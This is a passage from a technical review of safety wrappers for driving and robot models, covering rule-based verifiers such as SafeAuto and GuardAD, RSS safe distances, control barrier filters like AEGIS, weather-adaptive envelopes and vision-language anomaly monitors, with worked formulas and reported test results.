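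A weight learned this way measures how well a rule predicts the manoeuvres in the training data, not how much harm breaking the rule would do. If careful drivers often break a rule without consequences, its weight will be low, even if breaking it is occasionally fatal. A safety engineer might reasonably set the weights of a few such rules by hand.

A detector looks for lights and signs in the last frame of the video. The researchers fine-tuned it on 43,007 frames from less than 24 minutes of driving around San Diego. For DriveLM, lane lines come from a map. GPT-4o converts the car's recent speeds and headings into predicates. For BDD-X, it also converts the driving model's sentence into one of the 16 manoeuvres. The network then finds the most probable manoeuvre. If that contradicts the proposal, the wrapper queries the driving model again, either adding the inferred manoeuvre to the prompt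 or removing the rejected options.

#### How much the verifier adds

SafeAuto's main improvements come mostly from retraining the driving model and showing it similar past scenes, rather than from its verifier. On BDD-X, those parts cut the share of proposed manoeuvres that break a traffic rule from 11.64% to 5.90%. The verifier then cut it to 4.50%, a difference of about 30 decisions across 2,123 test conversations. On DriveLM, the verifier lowered the rate from 1.03% to 0.75%, or about two decisions out of 685.

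Adding the verifier to the otherwise complete system raised the accuracy of the chosen manoeuvre slightly, by 1.2 percentage points on BDD-X and 0.6 on DriveLM. The violation count probably uses the same rule list as the verifier. If so, it also misses every case in which the car drives through a red light at a steady speed.

Some violations remain after the check because other rules can outweigh a soft rule, and because the driving model can fail to follow the correction when the wrapper prompts it again.

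Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried using only the most common environmental predicates. Accuracy on BDD-X was 87.75% with the top five, 92.10% with the top ten and 92.18% with all 20. Average accuracy depends mostly on common situations, and a predicate that matters once in ten thousand scenes barely affects it, so these results don't show that ten predicates are enough for safety. When the researchers removed the driving model's proposal from the network, accuracy fell to 49.88%, so the rules are far too weak to choose manoeuvres by themselves.

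#### Is SafeAuto tied to one driving model?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues call SafeAuto "plug-and-play", but GuardAD describes it differently. Both descriptions are partly right, because each fits a different part of SafeAuto.

The complete system includes a retrained driving model, so it isn't a model-agnostic wrapper. The verifier alone needs no access to the driving model's weights, but it does need a named manoeuvre, a way to translate the model's answers into predicates, and rule weights trained for the particular set of manoeuvres, as the separate BDD-X and DriveLM versions show. The GuardAD paper's own experiments weaken its criticism, since Zhang, Yue and colleagues ran SafeAuto as a comparison on three driving models and it lowered the accident rate of all three.

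### Adding road users and time: GuardAD

SafeAuto's verifier has no predicates for pedestrians, cyclists or other cars, and it detects traffic lights and signs from a single frame. GuardAD covers other road users with its target predicates. It also uses the safety states of the last four steps to infer which constraints should apply now.

It does this with a Markov logic network whose rules span several frames. If Z_t is the set of constraints active in frame t, and Ẑ_t is the refined set that GuardAD uses for its decision, then

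p(Ẑ_t | Z_{t−n}, …, Z_{t−1}) ∝ exp( Σ w_k f_k ),

where w_k is the weight of rule k and f_k counts the cases in which that rule holds across the earlier frames and the candidate set. The researchers use n = 4. They call this a fourth-order Markov assumption, meaning that anything more than four steps old has no further influence.

Consider one rule, again with an invented weight: if a cyclist was approaching in front in an earlier frame, the car must slow down or stop now. The weight is 0.8, and there are two candidates, one with the constraint on and one with it off. Each frame with an approaching cyclist adds 0.8 to the first candidate's total and nothing to the second's. After m such frames, the probability that the constraint should be on is

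p = e^(0.8m) / (1 + e^(0.8m)).

One frame gives 0.69 and three frames give 0.92. With no cyclist, the formula still gives 0.50, so a usable monitor also needs a default rule that keeps the constraint off. The last column of the table includes such a rule, with a weight of 1.6.

| Frames with an approaching cyclist | Cyclist rule only | With the default rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
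| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

If the monitor turns the constraint on above 0.6, the version with the default rule needs three frames.

This works well for hazards that develop slowly. A cyclist who has been approaching for several seconds appears throughout the window long before the car has to brake, and one missed detection doesn't remove them from the calculation. The window also filters out brief false detections. If the detector reports a nonexistent cyclist in 5% of frames and these errors are independent, the chance that at least three of four frames contain one is only about 0.05%. The true benefit is smaller because real errors often persist while the same reflection or poster stays in view. If all four frames contained the same mistake, the monitor would give a wrong answer with high confidence.

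Waiting for a third sighting delays the response to sudden hazards. With frames 0.5 s apart, the third sighting of a pedestrian comes 1 s after the first, which misses the 0.98 s deadline in the previous section's example. With frames 0.1 s apart, the wait is 0.2 s.

A lower threshold shortens the wait. If missing a cyclist is three times as bad as stopping needlessly, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and a single frame is enough to reach it. But this works only if the probabilities are accurate, and weights chosen by hand don't guarantee that.

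GuardAD's equation has another problem with sudden hazards. The text describes refining the current frame's safety state, but the equation conditions only on earlier frames, and the text also says that all the evidence comes from steps t−n to t−1. Taken literally, this means a pedestrian who appears in the current frame has no influence until the next step, though the software may well handle this differently. Anyone reimplementing the method should include the current frame. They could also let a few urgent constraints take effect immediately while the window adds others or keeps them active, but this would expose the urgent constraints to flicker again.

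#### The violation test and its results

In the last step, GuardAD checks whether the proposed manoeuvre satisfies every constraint in the refined state. A single violation triggers the re-prompting described earlier. For example, "keep going" breaks the cyclist constraint, while "decelerate" satisfies it.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues sorted the accidents that remained in their main test, which used recorded accident cases and the DriveLM driving model. A language model judged which answers would lead to an accident. The counts below are out of roughly 10,000 judged answers.

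| Type of failure | No wrapper | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken traffic rule | 1,395 | 617 | 369 |
| Another road user appears or moves abruptly | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 |
| Unsafe choice by the driving model, without either of these | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 |
| Other, including wrong predicates and misread answers | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 |

SafeAuto more than halved accidents caused by broken traffic rules. It reduced accidents involving road users who act abruptly by only about 10%, whereas GuardAD reduced them by about two-thirds. SafeAuto's smaller reduction is consistent with its verifier having no predicates for road users.

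The new predicates probably explain much of GuardAD's advantage over SafeAuto, since GuardAD still did better with a window of one step instead of four. In another comparison, the accident rate (the share of answers that the judge ruled would end in an accident) was 64.13% without a wrapper, 48.32% with predicates for only the car and the traffic rules, 53.47% with predicates for only other road users, and 35.61% with both. The two separate reductions add up to 26.5 points, close to the 28.5-point reduction from using both, so the two groups of predicates seem to catch mostly different errors.

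Despite the large improvement on abrupt road users, these cases also barely test the delay caused by the window. They are recorded, so the car doesn't keep moving towards the pedestrian while the monitor gathers evidence.

### Constraints from robotics and software agents

Robotics researchers also check actions against constraints, but their methods are harder to apply to driving than they look. Code-as-Monitor (Zhou et al., 2025) uses a vision-language model to write short programs that monitor each stage of a robot's task. Each program tracks simple geometric elements, such as points and surfaces on the relevant objects, and checks conditions on them, for instance that a pan stays level while the robot carries it. The method relies on a known task to determine which objects to track. A car has a route, but the route doesn't determine which objects to track, such as a parked van that a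 child might run out from behind.

RoboFactory (2025), by Qin and colleagues, deals with several robots working on a shared task. Its constraints cover how a robot may handle an object, how the robots keep out of each other's way, and when each one may move. The system plans for all the robots, so it can make one arm wait for another, whereas a driving wrapper controls only one car and has to predict what other road users will do.

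AgentSpec (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a small language for writing rules for agents based on language models. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. Its designers also applied it to driving software, and the format suits traffic rules well. However, someone must still supply reliable predicates, and responses like asking the user only work if the action can wait, which is rarely true in a moving car.

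Zhang, Yue and colleagues included Code-as-Monitor and RoboFactory in their comparison. Accidents from broken rules fell slightly, from 1,395 to 1,324 with Code-as-Monitor and 1,294 with RoboFactory, but accidents involving abrupt road users rose from 1,316 to 1,502 and 1,351 respectively. The comparison may be unfair to both methods, because they came from other fields and the designers of a rival method set them up for driving. Still, the results suggest that a constraint checker built for robots needs substantial changes before it is useful in traffic.

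### When the monitor stays silent

Missed detections are dangerous in a rule-based monitor because it gives the same result for a missed cyclist as for an empty road. If the detector misses the cyclist, the condition "a cyclist is approaching in front" is false, so GuardAD activates no constraint and any manoeuvre passes, including "keep going". In SafeAuto's network, a rule with a false condition counts as holding in every world, so it adds the same amount to every total and cancels out.

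Small losses at each stage also add up. Suppose a detector finds 95% of hazardous road users, the software assigns the right predicates to 95% of those, and the rules cover 90% of the resulting situations. The monitor then catches at most 81% of the hazards. To reach the 98.4% required in the previous section's example, each of the three stages would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

One remedy is for the monitor to let the car hold its speed only when the sensors confirm that the region ahead is clear, rather than requiring it to slow down when a cyclist is present. The car then slows down if a camera is blocked or a detection is uncertain. This causes more false alarms, especially in rain, at night and beside parked cars, where sensors often can't confirm that the road is clear. The rule also fails if the detector is confident but wrong.

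A wrapper can also check whether the predicates make sense together. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) uses weighted rules about recognizable concepts to flag inputs unlike those a neural network was trained on. For a driving monitor, one such rule might be that a stop sign is red and has eight sides. If one detector reports a stop sign and another reports that the sign is round and blue, the low probability of that combination suggests a perception error. The method can't help with a cyclist whom every detector missed, because an apparently empty road is consistent with the rules.

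The monitor also raises no alarm in situations that no rule covers. Rules written for lights, signs and road users will allow a car to keep going towards a flooded underpass or a collapsed road surface. Zhang, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their predicates and rules don't cover all of the driving model's own bad decisions, and in their results accidents caused by such decisions fell by only 19%. Adding rules helps with situations someone has anticipated. To find the others, testers can collect accidents in which the monitor raised no alarm and check whether a detector missed something, which requires better sensing, or no rule applied, which requires a new rule.

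Even a correct detection and a suitable rule may not be enough, because the rule constrains only the name of the manoeuvre. The cyclist rule accepts "decelerate" whether the car slows by 1 km/h or by 20 km/h. For the same reason, a monitor that checked only the Alpamayo models' explanations would have missed their weak braking.

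## Limiting trajectories and control commands numerically

Waypoints specify a speed and path, which the name of a manoeuvre does not. If a driving model's waypoints are 0.5 s and 7 m apart, the planned speed is 14 m/s. A wrapper can check that speed against the distance to an obstacle, usually with time to collision, the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS, Mobileye's 2017 rules) or control barrier functions. These methods need the positions and speeds of nearby objects but do not have to interpret language.

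### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current motion. For one car behind another,

TTC = s / (v − v_L),

where s is the gap between the bumpers, v is the speed of the car behind and v_L is the speed of the car in front. The formula applies only while the gap is closing, so v must be larger than v_L. A monitor raises an alarm when TTC falls below a threshold. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a stationary obstacle 26 m away gives a TTC of 1.9 s.

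A car following 5 m behind another at the same speed never triggers the alarm, because the gap isn't closing. If the car in front then brakes hard, the monitor reacts too late.

A fixed threshold also suits only one range of speeds. By the stopping formula in the section on specifying errors, a threshold of 2 s leaves room to stop before a stationary obstacle only up to 24 m/s (86 km/h), even if the car brakes at 6 m/s² without delay. In slow traffic, the same threshold triggers braking long before the car needs it, which helps explain why the emergency brake that Li and colleagues tested kept stopping the car.

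### The safe distance of RSS

RSS replaces the assumption of constant motion with a worst case for both cars. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates during its response time and only then starts to brake. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max).

The symbols are:

- d_min, the minimum safe gap
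- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the response time of the rear car
- a, the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time
- b_min, the braking that the rear car is certain to apply afterwards
- b_max, the hardest braking available to the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third gives its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show, the cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped. Assuming the worst case also means that the wrapper does not have to predict what other drivers intend, an advantage that *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly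 Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out.

For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero, so the last term disappears. With a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and a response time ρ of 0.5 s, a car travelling at 50 km/h speeds up to 14.9 m/s and covers 7.2 m before braking. It needs another 18.5 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 26 m. With a response time of 1.77 s (explained in the section on interventions), the car covers 27.7 m before braking and 25.3 m afterwards, which roughly doubles the safe distance to 53 m. A wrapper's ρ has to include every delay counted in the earlier reaction-time budget.

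The table compares the distances at which two monitors would react to a stationary obstacle.

| Speed | TTC below 2 s | RSS, ρ = 0.5 s | RSS, ρ = 1.77 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 12 m | 30 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 26 m | 53 m |
| 80 km/h | 44 m | 56 m | 98 m |
| 110 km/h | 61 m | 99 m | 154 m |

RSS also catches a car that follows too closely at a constant gap, which TTC misses. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the front one can brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap with the shorter response time is 13.6 m, so a car 5 m behind violates RSS.

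When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both have to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, describes this as a shared responsibility, so the safe distance includes how far each car travels while responding and braking. With the values above and both cars at 50 km/h, this distance is about 51 m. RSS also sets a safe sideways distance, so that a car travelling normally in the next lane doesn't cause braking.

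Once the gap is too short, the rules require a "proper response". In the version on Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page, the car brakes until it has restored the safe distance or stopped. A wrapper that tests only the present gap therefore acts after the violation has begun. Testing every waypoint lets the wrapper reject a plan that would violate the safe distance two seconds from now, but it must then predict where the other car will be.

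### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safe region into a limit on the next command. The designer chooses a function h of the state x (the car's position and speed, and those of the obstacle) that is positive or zero when the situation is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer sets. (In the general theory, α can be any suitable increasing function of h.) Far from the boundary h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. If the situation starts out safe and every command satisfies the condition, it stays safe.

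Suppose that h = gap − 4 m, so the car must keep 4 m from a stationary obstacle. The gap is 12 m, the proposed speed is 8 m/s and α is 0.5 per second. Then h is 8 m. The gap shrinks at the speed of the car, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ αh = 0.5 × 8 = 4 m/s.

The filter permits 4 m/s. This limit falls as the gap closes, to 2 m/s at 8 m and zero at 4 m. A smaller α makes the filter more cautious. At the initial gap, an α of 0.25 would permit only 2 m/s, while an α of 1 would permit the full 8 m/s proposed.

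#### Choosing the closest permitted command

With a single speed to adjust, the filter takes the lower of the proposed speed and the limit. When the command has several components, it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where u_prop is the proposed command, u is the command the filter will send and ‖u − u_prop‖² is the squared difference between them. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the difference is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the filter moves to the nearest point on the boundary of the permitted set. Engineers call this a quadratic programme, and a computer usually solves a small one within milliseconds.

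For example, a robot that can move in any direction might propose moving straight ahead at 8 m/s with an obstacle 30° to its left. Its speed towards the obstacle would be 6.9 m/s. If the limit in that direction is 4 m/s, the closest permitted velocity is 5.5 m/s ahead and 1.5 m/s to the right, so the robot slows and veers away. A car that veered could enter another lane, so its programme needs further constraints for the lane edges and other road users. The designer also has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking, because that weighting determines whether the "closest" command brakes or swerves.

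In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) give conditions under which the resulting command varies without sudden jumps. They also study what happens when the real dynamics differ slightly from the assumed ones.

#### Why a car needs a different barrier

The 4 m/s example assumes the filter can set speed instantly. That is roughly true of a slow robot, but a car takes time to slow down. At 14 m/s with a 12 m gap, the filter would still output "4 m/s", although the car needs 16 m to stop even when braking at 6 m/s². *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory with automotive applications, covers both parts of this problem: actuator limits, and barriers that a command affects only after a delay, such as a gap controlled through acceleration.

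One remedy is to put the stopping distance into the barrier. With braking b,

h = gap − 4 − v²/(2b).

The command is now an acceleration u, which is negative for braking, and the condition works out as

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

In the original example, with v = 8 m/s and b = 6 m/s², h is 2.7 m and the filter requires braking of at least 5 m/s². When h reaches zero, it requires the full 6 m/s², which the car can achieve if b is accurate. This barrier resembles the RSS distance without a response time, which a usable barrier would include.

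### AEGIS: a barrier around a robot model

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a barrier filter called AEGIS around a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. The filter's calculations require the shape and position of an obstacle, and the difficulty was deriving these from camera images and a written instruction.

When the robot receives a task such as picking up a bowl, a separate vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". An object detector finds the carton in the image. Depth cameras turn that region into a cloud of 3D points, and the software removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the quadratic programme adjusts the arm's proposed motion when h would fall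 too fast. With α at 10 per second, a gripper 1 cm from the obstacle may approach it at no more than 0.1 m/s. The same α would be useless in the car example because it would permit 80 m/s at a 12 m gap.

The test, SafeLIBERO, adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it in the arm's path. Each version has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The robot model was the openly available π0.5.

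| | Episodes without collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, arm may shift only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| With AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, arm may shift and rotate | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| With AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Safety and task success rose together because an arm that knocks things over often ruins its own task. Long tasks were the exception. With rotation allowed, AEGIS raised their collision-free share from 16.5% to 59.8%, but their completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that an arm pushed off its usual course can end up in positions that are rare in the training data, where π0.5 behaves erratically. A driving model could also behave erratically after a wrapper moves the car to the edge of its lane.

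Solving the programme took 0.36 ms per step. Identifying and locating the obstacle takes far longer, so AEGIS does this once at the start of an episode and treats the obstacle's position as fixed. This works for a stationary object such as a milk carton but would fail for a moving cyclist.

### Moving obstacles and more of the arm

Two filters from 2026 start from that weakness. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, which updates the obstacles at every step. It uses the robot model's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the image influence the output. In π0.5, a single attention component reliably indicates the object that the arm is about to touch. KNOWS treats every object except that one as an obstacle. An image-segmentation network and depth cameras provide the locations.

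Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS, which received the obstacle's exact initial position from the simulator and never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the shares of episodes with a collision were:

| | Stationary obstacle | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Position fixed at the start | 20.8% | 70.8% |
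| KNOWS | 27.4% | 26.9% |

A filter that used an outdated position performed barely better than no filter. On stationary obstacles, KNOWS did somewhat worse than the competing method, which had perfect information. Its steps took 49.3 ms in total, just under the 50 ms between commands, with π0.5 running on a second graphics processor.

Park and colleagues call KNOWS model-agnostic because any model built on attention could use it without retraining. It doesn't meet the definition used here, because it reads the model's internal activity and someone has to find the right attention component in each new model. Using attention to identify the target also has little use in driving. A robot arm has to touch one object, so that object must be removed from the list of obstacles, but a car has to avoid every object. The finding that object positions must be kept current does apply to driving.

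The other filter, from *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), protects more of the robot. AEGIS and KNOWS guard only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table. Agarwal placed five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own constraint in one quadratic programme. With stationary obstacles, this reduced the collision rate from 31.3% with only the gripper guarded to 25.2%. When an obstacle moves, a lightweight tracking method moves its ellipsoid with it.

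Across six patterns of obstacle motion, one of them stationary, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%. Agarwal also ran AEGIS on the same episodes, and its collision rate was 35.7%. The filter raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. AEGIS reached 44.9% on this measure, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A small physical robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. In Agarwal's independent rerun, AEGIS avoided collisions with stationary obstacles in 69.3% of episodes, close to the published 68.9%.

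Both AEGIS and Agarwal's filter need only the proposed motion, the instruction and the robot's sensor readings. They can therefore wrap any model that commands the gripper's motion in the same format, although the published tests cover only versions of π0.5.

The filters also differ when no command satisfies every constraint. KNOWS stops the robot, whereas Agarwal's software logs the problem and sends the unfiltered command. That is a poor choice for a car, because the proposed command is least trustworthy when there are obstacles on every side. Stopping isn't always safe in traffic either, so a driving wrapper needs a tested fallback controller for this case.

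### Adapting the envelope to snow and fog

A car needs more distance on snow than on dry asphalt, but keeping that distance in all conditions would make it needlessly slow on dry roads. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust the safety envelope to the conditions. A conventional controller, not the model, drives the car by planning a few moments ahead and choosing the best commands within the envelope.

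Every two seconds, the vision-language model labels the front-camera image with a road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, the time of day and the amount of artificial light. A table converts the surface into a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The other labels determine a visibility score between 0 and 1. The controller runs 20 times a second using the latest values, so it never waits for the model, which takes 1.18 s per image.

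Friction limits the braking deceleration in the RSS formula to at most μg, where g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). In the 50 km/h example with a 0.5 s response time, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle grows from 26 m to about 35 m on the wet road and 64 m on snow. Poor visibility adds a margin that increases with speed.

Friction also links braking to steering, because the tyres have one budget for both:

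√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is the acceleration or braking along the road and a_y the sideways acceleration in a curve. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car at 50 km/h needs 1.93 m/s² sideways. Snow allows 1.96 m/s² in total, which leaves less than 0.4 m/s² for braking. An RSS check that considered only the distance ahead would assume braking that the car doesn't have. The controller therefore slows down before the bend.

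#### The tests

Yang and colleagues ran 198 closed-loop trials in CARLA at 40 to 90 km/h. In the hardest group, a car in front braked sharply to a stop. The table shows the share of successful runs out of 18 in each cell. One method in the comparison, VLM-MPC, uses a vision-language model to set the controller's speed and following distance but has no envelope.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
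|---|---|---|---|
| No envelope | 100% | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| VLM-MPC | 100% | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Envelope fixed for dry roads | 100% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the fixed envelope, the car usually kept enough distance on snow, but it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. Adapting the envelope only to friction eliminated the failures on snow but left one in the rain. When the envelope adapted only to visibility, no rain runs failed, but half the snow runs still did.

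With no car in front, VLM-CASE completed all 18 runs on snow, at an average of 44 km/h, while the fixed envelope completed 6. Every controller succeeded behind a car moving at constant speed, but VLM-CASE widened its average gap from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night.

These are large differences, and the separate tests of friction and visibility make the explanation convincing. However, the test conditions favored the method. Fine-tuning raised the share of images in which the vision-language model got all four labels right from 42.5% to 98.3%, but the test images came from the same simulator and used the same categories as the fine-tuning data. The researchers also matched the three friction values to the simulated surfaces. On a real road, "snow" covers everything from fresh powder to polished ice, and black ice can look like a wet surface. Mistaking snow for a wet road shortens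 the safe distance in the example by 28 m.

Delay also matters. If the surface changes just after the camera takes an image, the new label can arrive more than three seconds later, after a car at 90 km/h has travelled about 80 m. The camera captures the road ahead of the car, which offsets part of that distance.

The envelope would work with any source of driving commands, but Yang and colleagues tested it with conventional controllers, not as a wrapper around a driving model.

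#### Adjusting caution by what the obstacle is

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) adjusts α instead. Its vision-language model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a small wheeled robot should yield to what the camera shows, and a higher rating lowers α. In simulation, the robot left 1.55 m around a person and 1.14 m around a harmless object in the same place. With a filter that used only geometry, it left 0.96 m around both. The extra room helped when a standing person suddenly walked into the robot's path.

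The rating can't raise α above a limit set by geometry and speed, and the filter ignores any rating older than 1.8 s. At worst, then, a wrong rating returns the robot to the geometric filter. In VLM-CASE, a wrong "dry" likewise returns the car to the fixed envelope, but that envelope failed in half the snow runs. A safer design could start from cautious friction values and let the model relax them only when another sensor agrees.

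### What "guarantee" covers

All of these methods come with proofs, but the proofs depend on assumptions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) states that under RSS there are no collisions if everyone follows the rules, with the safe distance calculated from known response times, accelerations and braking. The theorem for AEGIS shows that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. In the full test, 31% of episodes still ended with a collision, which Hu and colleagues attribute to misidentified or badly located obstacles and to parts of the arm that the theorem doesn't cover.

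Better perception would not close the whole gap. When Agarwal gave the five-ellipsoid filter the exact shape and position of stationary obstacles, collisions still occurred in 14.4% of episodes. Some of these may be harmless, since the test counts any displacement above 1 mm as a collision, whatever caused it. But the filter also approximates how the arm's links move, holds each command for a twentieth of a second, and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. Park and colleagues use the term more carefully, describing their barrier as a practical margin without a formal certificate.

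The braking assumption deserves the most attention in a car. Suppose the wrapper accepts the 26 m gap at 50 km/h because it assumes braking of 6 m/s², but the road allows only 4 m/s². In the worst case that RSS considers, the car hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h, even though the calculation and the measured distance were both correct. A builder should record the assumed braking, response time and position error next to any claimed guarantee, and choose values that hold on the worst road where the car may drive.

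Even with perfect values, the proofs cover only collisions between objects. If a driving model misreads a no-entry sign and turns into an empty one-way street, the time to collision is infinite, the distance is safe under RSS and the barrier function is far from zero. All three methods treat a police officer at the roadside with a raised hand as a pedestrian clear of the path, so the car may drive on. For a red light, the wrapper can place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the stop line, and the same formulas then stop the car. This would also work for the officer's signal if another part of the wrapper recognises the gesture and determines where the car should stop.

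## Using a second vision-language model as the monitor

Some hazards depend on what a scene means. Suppose a lorry is carrying traffic lights to a building site. A detector correctly reports red lights, a rule-based monitor applies its red-light rule, and the car stops on an open road. An engineer could write an exception for lorries, but not for every odd combination of familiar objects. A second vision-language model might recognise such cases, as well as a police officer's raised hand, without anyone listing them in advance.

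In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) use the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights to define a semantic anomaly. A scene is anomalous when at least one relationship between two objects, R(o_i, o_j), lies outside C, the set of relationships a driver would expect. Traffic lights and lorries are both ordinary, but "carried on" is not an expected relationship between them. Nobody can list C in full, so the monitor has to rely on the second model's general knowledge.

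### The semantic observer study

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose running such a model once or twice a second alongside the car's main control loop. They chose Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which NVIDIA made by further training Qwen2.5-VL on robotics data. For video, the model receives five frames covering five seconds and answers either "Normal" or "Anomaly". A confident "Anomaly" would hand control to a fail-safe system.

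The first test used 1,715 photographs of damaged roads and 447 of ordinary city streets. The best version flagged 47.0% of the damaged roads, and 82.8% of its alarms were correct. The second figure meets the researchers' safety goal of 80% but means little here, because flagging every photograph would have scored 79%. The model also flagged 168 of the 447 ordinary streets.

The second test used video clips for practising the hazard perception part of the British driving test. The researchers compared three number formats for the model's weights: BF16 (16 bits per weight), INT8 (8 bits) and NF4 (4 bits). Using fewer bits saves memory and sometimes makes the model run faster.

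| Format | Hazardous windows flagged, of 66 | Ordinary windows flagged, of 180 | Time per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 51 (77.3%) | 84 (46.7%) | 0.485 s |
| INT8 | 50 (75.8%) | 81 (45.0%) | 0.787 s |
| NF4 | 7 (10.6%) | 18 (10.0%) | 0.436 s |

With NF4, the model flagged hazards and ordinary driving at almost the same rate, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. It still had the highest accuracy of the three, at 68.7%, because most windows were ordinary and it rarely raised an alarm. On photographs, NF4 had done slightly better than INT8. A builder who compresses a monitor therefore has to retest it on the kind of input it will receive in the car.

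BF16 is the only reasonable choice of the three, but even it flagged nearly half of the ordinary windows. Runwal and colleagues advise against using the observer as the only safety layer until it catches at least 90% of hazards.

#### Where the fifty-fold speed-up comes from

The study claims its optimisations cut the time per inference from about 25 s to about 500 ms. The optimised version uses two techniques that the 25 s baseline lacked, NVFP4 (another 4-bit format) and FlashAttention2 (a faster way to compute attention).

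The table shows that compression contributed almost nothing to the speed-up. The uncompressed BF16 version already takes 0.485 s with FlashAttention2, so the speed-up must come from FlashAttention2 and other differences from the baseline. One of these may be the length of the answer, since the video version could generate at most three tokens (words or parts of words) and the researchers credit such limits with much of the speed. The study reports no accuracy for NVFP4, the format behind its headline figure. Given what happened to NF4, it isn't safe to assume that NVFP4 works on video.

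The times come from a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car's computer may be slower. Even at these speeds, a hazard that appears just after one check can go undetected for 1.5 s, because the next check is a second away and takes another half-second to produce a result. This exceeds the 0.98 s available in the earlier braking example. Runwal and colleagues argue that semantic hazards develop over seconds. That is plausible for a lorry carrying traffic lights, but detecting a child who runs out from behind it requires a faster monitor. In their survey, Li and colleagues also give about one check a second as typical for monitors that reason about a scene, and they consider this too slow for high-speed collisions.

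The study tests only detection. It used no vehicle, and no alarm changed how a car drove. Neither test covered misread traffic signals, although the paper opens with traffic lights on a lorry.

### Judging the action as well as the scene

A car can drive safely through a strange scene. If the driving model correctly ignores the traffic lights on the lorry, an "Anomaly" verdict would be a false alarm. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, addresses this problem by asking the second model what the car should do and comparing the answer with what the car did.

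The monitor first receives 2.5 seconds of video ending before the decisive moment, and chooses between continuing, slowing, stopping and waiting. It then receives a short description of the car's actual motion and checks whether that motion is compatible with its choice. "Continue", for example, is compatible with slowing slightly but not with a full stop.

The researchers tested this on 235 computer-generated clips, some based on real incidents. The clips included traffic signals carried as cargo and stop signs printed on clothing and billboards. The two-stage monitor caught 77.3% of the wrong actions and flagged 12.0% of the right ones. When asked for a verdict in one step, the same model caught 53.6% and flagged 7.2%. The researchers used these same clips to choose the prompt from more than 30 wordings, so the monitor would probably do worse on new clips.

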